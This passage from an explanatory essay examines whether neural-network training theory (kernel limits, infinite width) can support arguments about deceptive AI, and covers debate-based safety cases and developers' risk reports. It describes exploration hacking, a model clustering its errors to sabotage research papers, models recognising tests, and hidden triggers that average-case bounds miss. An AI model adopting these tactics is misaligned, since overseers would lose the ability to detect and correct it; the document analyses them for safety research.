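The experiments bear on a related argument, that deceptive models are likely because many different goals could motivate deception. Belrose and Pope reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), partly because the same reasoning leads to false predictions elsewhere in deep learning. The digit task illustrates such a false prediction. More than half of all labellings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and a fraction of only about 10⁻²⁵ get three or fewer wrong. Giving each labelling equal weight would therefore predict about 50 errors, but the trained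 networks averaged about two.

The probability of a class of models is the number of functions in it times their average probability, so the number still matters. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the prior's preference for low-error functions became too weak to offset their rarity, and the far more numerous functions with larger errors dominated. An estimate for deceptive models would need both the number of such functions and their average probability, and the experiments with digits measure neither.

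### The dispute over feature learning

Critics in the alignment community objected that the NNGP cannot learn features. Conditioning an infinitely wide random network on training data changes the distribution of its weights only in the last layer. Any useful detector, such as one for cars or human approval, would already have to be present in the earlier, random layers. The critics therefore expected gradient descent and the NNGP to stop matching on harder tasks, where networks depend on what their hidden layers learn.

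One of the defenders' two replies was that feature learning reduces the number of neurons needed but does not change which functions a network tends to learn. They argued that a narrow network must adapt its early layers because random ones could not express the answer, whereas a very wide layer contains enough random features for the last layer to combine. The critics answered that widening a network, redrawing all its weights at random until it fits the data, and training it by gradient descent are three different procedures, and that nobody had shown they tend to produce the same functions.

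The other reply was that a theory can predict behaviour without describing neurons. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weights every program by its brevity and discards those that contradict the data, also learns no features. The critics thought this reply overlooked evidence from pretraining. Features learned there help with later tasks, so it would be odd if they did not also help with the task on which the network learned them.

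*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025, with Mingard as a coauthor) partly supports each side. On functions that build up in steps, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, trained networks beat their NTK predictors by orders of magnitude once they had about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two did about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples. Fixed features can therefore be a severe handicap that may not show up on easy image tasks.

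However, how much the features changed did not predict how well a network did on new data. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed about as much with shuffled labels, from which there is nothing to learn, as with correct ones. On the stepwise functions, correct labels produced a larger change than shuffled ones. When Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, that difference disappeared, but the test error stayed about the same.

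The argument about goals needs a prior that assigns the right probabilities to behaviours. The defenders are right that such a prior can be specified without features, but a kernel with fixed features gives badly wrong probabilities on the stepwise functions. A policy such as "cooperate if this is a test, otherwise pursue another aim" also combines several conditions, so there is little reason to trust the prior for it.

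### A kernel learner as an ensemble

Another objection is that kernel learners don't pick out one simple explanation at all. In a toy model of an infinitely wide network, d training examples have labels of +1 or −1, and the last hidden layer contains a huge number of fixed features. A fraction p of them match every label, and the rest are coin flips. Gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which makes each weight proportional to its feature's agreement with the labels. That agreement is d for a perfect feature and typically about √d, with either sign, for a random one. Adding everything up, the perfect and random features contribute to the fitted labels in the ratio

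p d : (1 − p)

So the perfect features account for most of the learned function only if d is larger than about 1/p. If a feature that takes C bits to specify makes up 2^(−C) of all features, the network needs about 2^C examples to learn it. For C = 40 that is about a trillion, whereas Solomonoff induction would need a number roughly proportional to C. In small experiments consistent with this, narrow networks trained on four points in a plane produced varied, jagged functions, while wide ones converged on a single smooth function.

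The toy model overstates the damage in one respect, because the coin-flip features cancel out on a new input. With 1,000 examples and one perfect feature in 10,000, the output is about 0.09 instead of 1, but it still has the right sign, which is enough for classification. But real random features are not pure noise, and many partly right features could outweigh a few fully right ones.

The same calculation suggests that a network can keep several goals from training rather than only the simplest. In the coin game, both "towards the coin" and "to the right" are perfect features during training. Suppose nine-tenths of the perfect features follow the right-hand direction and one-tenth follow the coin. If the coin is on the left after training, the network's score for going right is about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it goes right. But it has kept both tendencies in proportion to how common they were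 at initialisation, and a stronger signal from the coin could make it go left.

This weakness is specific to the kernel limit. In the feature-learning limit, which is also an infinite-width limit, training can change the features, so a network is not confined to the mixture it had at initialisation.

### Which algorithms an infinite transformer can learn

Kinds of simplicity other than program length also matter. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, ask which algorithms a transformer can learn well enough to apply them to ever larger problems. In their definition, a transformer captures a task if, after training on problems up to size T₀, it needs only about a constant times log(T/T₀) extra examples to be right with high probability at size T. Each doubling of the problem size can therefore require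 about the same number of new examples, whereas a model that needed many more would be relearning the task.

Their bound comes from the time it takes to compute the infinite network's predictions. In the kernel limit, each prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, which a computer can estimate in time that grows roughly as T³. If the network has learned a task, this calculation solves the task. The network therefore cannot learn a task that no algorithm can solve, even on most inputs, in about T³ steps. The bound tightens to about T² if finite transformers approach their infinite limits fast enough, which Davidovich and Ringel assume for networks that learn features. Under that assumption, feature learning may greatly reduce the data a network needs without letting it learn algorithms that require more computation.

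In the experiments, transformers captured sorting, a simple copying task and, on average, a search for a three-token string. They failed at parsing sentences from a nested grammar, as the tighter bound predicts. They also failed to find shortest paths and minimum cuts in graphs, even with 40 layers. The computational complexity of both graph tasks is within the bounds, so low complexity is necessary but not sufficient for capture.

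This resembles one consideration that Hubinger expects to count against deceptive models. A deceptive model has to work out on every input that it should play along with training, which takes extra computation, and training may favour faster algorithms. But the bounds restrict how computation grows with the length of the input, so they don't exclude a fixed number of extra steps. They also apply only to single predictions, so they don't cover models that write down intermediate reasoning, which could include long deliberation.

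### From functions to goals

None of these priors is defined over goals. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a tutorial from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, shows how large the gap is. For a list of inputs with labels y, the kernel limit gives an explicit prior:

log P(y) = constant − ½ Σ_i (v_i · y)² / λ_i

where v_i and λ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. Labellings that line up with large eigenvalues are likely. In the tutorial's example most of the eigenvectors look like sine waves, and its authors know of no way to express "is this network deceptive?" in terms of them.

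Hubinger bridges the gap by assuming that a model consists of a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective, and that only the objective differs between honest and deceptive models. The model with the shortest objective is then the simplest. Hubinger uses this picture for convenience and doubts that real models will look like it. Hubinger separately cites the results of Mingard and colleagues as evidence that similar training runs end in similar models whatever path they take. Hubinger leans only slightly towards that view, and notes that language models fine-tuned on the same data have generalised very differently.

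Carlsmith, who cites the same research but hasn't examined it in depth, questions whether only the objective differs, because the reasoning behind deception may need its own parameters. Any saving from a simpler goal may also be tiny. An honest model and a deceptive one both need the concept of honesty to predict what people want, so the only difference is which concept the model's motivation points to. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most 50 bits on average, which at one parameter per bit is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

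Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on the premise about Bayesian sampling. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, the mechanism Carlsmith finds most convincing, 50 parameters are negligible. If the probability of a function halves with every extra bit, a 50-bit difference makes the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The Levin bound doesn't establish such a ratio, because it only sets upper limits on probability. Program length also depends on the programming language, and switching languages could easily change it by more than 50 bits. Taken literally, a bias this strong would have odd results. Carlsmith notes that a model trained entirely on gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal.

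One could use the prior to predict behaviour directly, without referring to goals. Suppose a score of +1 means that a model cooperates, as it does in training, and a negative score means that it has turned against its developers. If the infinite-width kernel gives training and deployment a similarity of 0.99, the Gaussian process predicts a score of 0.99 in deployment with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the probability of a negative score is about one in a trillion. But if a trained network has learned to distinguish the two situations, as with the sticker on the stop sign, the similarity in its own kernel could be only 0.5. The same formula then gives a 28% probability of a negative score.

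## Average-case limits and worst-case safety claims

Suppose a developer could prove that a trained network is close to its infinite limit, and that the limit is safe. Whether the network is also safe depends on which inputs the proof covers. Let g(x) be the gap between the network's output and its limit's output at input x. Theorems bound this gap in three ways.

| Closeness | What the theorem guarantees | Safety claim it supports |
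| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | The mean of g(x)² over a stated distribution of inputs is at most ε² | Failures are rare on inputs from that distribution |
| At a fixed input | For any one input x, g(x) exceeds ε with probability at most δ over the random initial weights | The network is probably safe on a short list of inputs chosen in advance |
| Uniform | g(x) is at most ε for every input in a stated set | The network is safe on every input in the set |

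Suppose the limit's score clears a safety threshold by at least 0.5 on every input. If the finite network's score is within 0.01 of the limit's on every input, the network is safe too. If 0.01 is only the root-mean-square gap between the two scores, the network may fail on some inputs. A failure requires a squared gap of at least 0.25. The mean squared gap is 0.0001, so at most 4 inputs in 10,000 can fail.

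### Inputs chosen before and after training

Closeness at each fixed input does not imply uniform closeness, though the two are easy to confuse because the theorem applies to any input. Suppose training leaves every network with exactly one bad input, chosen at random from a million. The chance that a network is bad at any given input is then one in a million, even though every network has a bad input.

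If a developer writes down 1,000 test prompts before training, the theorem limits the chance that the network is bad on any of them to at most 0.1%. It puts no limit on the chance that an attacker who examines the finished network will find an input on which it is bad.

The simplest way to get a uniform bound is to add up the failure probabilities of all the inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so the failure probability for each prompt, δ, has to be below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. If δ shrinks as e^(−cp) with the width p, then cp has to exceed about 11,500. If c is 1, this takes a practical width of roughly 11,500 units per layer, but if c is 0.0001, it takes 115 million. The probability bound behind the poisoning certificates has this form, with an unknown c. The uniform transformer bound of Gibson and Reisinger shows that more careful proofs can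 avoid the penalty for long texts.

For models that write text, even a uniform bound on the difference between a network and its limit has to be very tight. Suppose that, whatever the text so far, their next-token probabilities are close enough for the two to pick the same token 99.9% of the time. They may then agree on a whole 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time, so the network could have a probability of up to 63% of giving an answer that the limit never gives. Reducing that maximum to 1% requires agreement on about 99.999% of tokens.

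### One bad input in a billion

A network and its infinite limit could give the same output on all but one of a billion equally likely inputs. If the limit refuses a dangerous request on that one input and scores 1, while the network complies and scores 0, the squared gap is 1 on that input and 0 on the rest, so the mean squared gap is 10⁻⁹.

A billion random queries produce one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. An attacker who knows an input that triggers a failure can cause one every time. Without knowing such an input, an attacker with a copy of the weights could find one by random guessing, which takes about 12 days on average at 1,000 guesses a second, and then share it with anyone.

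The typical gap depends heavily on which power we raise the gap to before averaging. With squares, it is (10⁻⁹)^(1/2), or about 0.00003. With 20th powers it is (10⁻⁹)^(1/20), or 0.35, and with 100th powers it is 0.81. The uniform gap is 1. Most theorems on wide networks that average over inputs use squares, which are easy to calculate with but give rare, large gaps very little weight.

At realistic widths, the proven bounds are still larger than 10⁻⁹. Even the best mean-field bounds on the mean squared gap are of order 1/p, where p is the width. At a width of 16,384, that is 0.00006 if the constant is 1. Such a bound would still hold if the network failed completely on one input in 16,384, or about 61,000 times a day for a service with a billion daily requests. To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁹, the network would need a billion units per layer.

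Average closeness can't rule out such failures, but this doesn't mean that real networks have them. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise warns that arguments from average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states.

### When the inputs change

An average also depends on the distribution that someone chose for it. Most limit theorems assume that training examples come from one fixed distribution, and measure the gap on the same distribution. Let W be the largest factor by which any input is more common in use than in training. Then

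mean squared gap in use ≤ W × mean squared gap in training

If requests about a certain drug go from one in a million during training to one in a thousand after a news story, W is at least 1,000, and a bound of 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻³ at best. If an input never occurs in training, W is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Evidence that the limit is safe has the same weakness if it is an average over training inputs, so a change in the inputs can undermine two premises of a limit argument at once.

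A uniform bound over a set doesn't have this problem as long as the new inputs stay within the set. Reinforcement learning is especially difficult for average bounds because the model's behaviour determines which inputs it receives next. UK AISI asks whether theories of supervised training can be extended to data that shift as the model improves, and says it knows of no prior work on this question.

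### Asymptotic guarantees and debate

UK AISI is pursuing another kind of theorem, which it calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The institute hopes to use these proofs in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It reasons that tests of current models may be too weak as evidence, while full formal verification may be too hard.

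The most developed example concerns debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides who wins. The winner gets the reward. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply it to an agent that does AI research inside a sealed data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then its operators reset the data centre. The safety case has to establish four claims:

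1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly larger ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Only the second claim could be established by a theorem. A full process would expand every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each end point. If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep, this process requires a million judgements, while a real debate follows a single path of six steps. The proof has to show that good debaters, who can anticipate where each path leads, reach nearly the same answers as the full process.

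An obstacle to debate is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with feasible computation. Prover-estimator debate is meant to make such arguments a losing strategy. One debater splits its answer into subclaims, and the other assigns each a probability. The final answer must be stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't alter it. Otherwise the protocol returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

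Even a complete proof would leave much to establish by other means. For example, the full process could be wrong if judges share a bias, and repeating a debate wouldn't fix that. If a false paper has a 1% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it passes all three once in a million cases, but a paper that exploits a blind spot common to all the checks might pass every time.

### Low stakes and high stakes

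The third and fourth claims depend on a setting where single mistakes do little damage. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and k the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. After T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of order

ρ k √T + ρ ε′ T

Take ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, and set the hidden constants to 1. After a million decisions the bound is 11,000, or 0.011 per decision. After 100 million it is 0.002 per decision, and it keeps falling towards 0.001. This is again an average, so the loss from any single decision can still be the full ρ. That is tolerable for one bad experiment in a research project, but not for one action that lets a model escape.

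Buhl and colleagues say the last two claims fail in high-stakes settings. One idea for such settings is to apply the checks to many candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. Buhl and colleagues don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques, even in low-stakes settings.

### Errors that a model can place

UK AISI raises a further problem with success rates of the form 1 − ε. Standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random draws from the data distribution, but in the worst case for safety, a capable model controls where those errors occur.

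Suppose the research agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.001, and that sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions in the same run. If errors are independent, a run has one error on average, and ten or more occur in about one in nine million runs, so sabotage is very unlikely over 10,000 runs. But the ten million actions in those runs include about 10,000 errors. A model that could group its errors, ten to a run, would sabotage about 1,000 papers at the same error rate.

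The debate sketch partly protects against this. It assumes that every error has the worst possible consequences, and it uses regular resets to stop errors from building up across runs. But to rule out the saved-up errors in the example, the developer would need a limit on the errors within each run, because a limit on the average over runs still allows errors to cluster in a few of them. Buhl and colleagues also note that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because they all use the same underlying system.

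UK AISI's agenda includes the open question of how to limit what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases. UK AISI also asks for bounds that connect an attacker's influence to the severity of the resulting mistake, which could be a typo in a hospital discharge note or a recommendation of 100 times the right dose.

### Equilibria and infinite networks

An asymptotic guarantee about debate and a theorem about infinite width idealise different things. The debate theorem assumes players who can hardly improve, whatever the size of their networks. A width theorem describes how training changes a very large network, whether or not the training signal rewards the right behaviour. Neither idealisation implies the other, since Mei and colleagues found that an infinitely wide network can get stuck with a high error, and a network of modest size could in principle play a simple game perfectly.

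To apply to a real system, a width theorem needs the closeness premise, and a debate guarantee needs the claim that training has reached an equilibrium. The main threat to the equilibrium claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose a debater earns an average reward of 0.7 but could earn 0.9 with an honest counterargument that it never tries. Its reward levels off at 0.7, which looks just like convergence. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule this out, although they list ideas, such as training a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.

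Existing infinite-width theorems are poorly suited to supplying the missing convergence proof, because they mostly assume fixed training examples with fixed targets. Debaters generate their own training data, and the best move for each depends on how the other plays. UK AISI observes that learning theory guarantees convergence to a near-optimum only for convex problems. It is more hopeful about approaches closer to real neural networks, such as singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the loss around a network's weights.

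### The dispute over average-case theory

Simon and colleagues accept the focus on averages but still expect the theory to help with safety. They list rigorous foundations for AI safety work among its goals, alongside practical ones such as less hyperparameter tuning. They argue, in part, that a technology is hard to regulate if nobody can describe it clearly. They also hope to support mechanistic interpretability, the study of the features and algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in that field often assume, for instance, that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold.

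Critics in the AI safety community doubt that infinite-limit theories are very useful, because they don't try to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned and so can't be used to audit it. These critics regard muP as the theories' only notable practical success, and think that experiments or simple toy models could have led to the same rules. A defender of the mathematics argues that sophisticated theories of training have connected so poorly with frontier models because they lack a good account of the structure of data.

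The two sides disagree less about auditing than they appear to. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour and goals to psychology. They concede that their theory is too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own, and they expect it to break down in small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. A hidden trigger, whether planted in a model or acquired by accident, could easily be such a case.

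The claim that the theory has no practical use beyond muP seems too strong. Simon and colleagues point to data attribution methods based on the NTK, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. An auditor could use such a method to look for the source of a harmful output, but would first have to find the output. ARC's estimates of rare events from a network's weights are aimed at that earlier step, and they concern particular networks, though so far mainly random ones.

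### What developers' safety arguments rest on

AI companies currently argue for safety differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company supports this second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and tests of those models. Further claims concern monitoring and other safeguards that would limit the harm. These are judgements of likelihood, with wording such as "somewhat unlikely", and not mathematical guarantees.

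The difference between average and worst-case behaviour also matters when testing for misalignment. Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Ordinary testing will probably find a pervasive problem, because almost any sample of behaviour would contain it. A context-dependent problem may be as hard to find as one bad input in a billion. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibility that some forms of context-dependent misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models could recognise tests more often than it believes.

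Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but more because the models had limited capabilities than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

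Fuller access to the evidence would not settle the matter by itself. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. A theory that predicted what a given training process produces would provide a different kind of evidence. The most relevant question is which optimisers and architectures favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI lists it as unsolved.

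The claim that models lack strong covert capabilities gets harder to defend as models improve. METR had much fuller access to internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.
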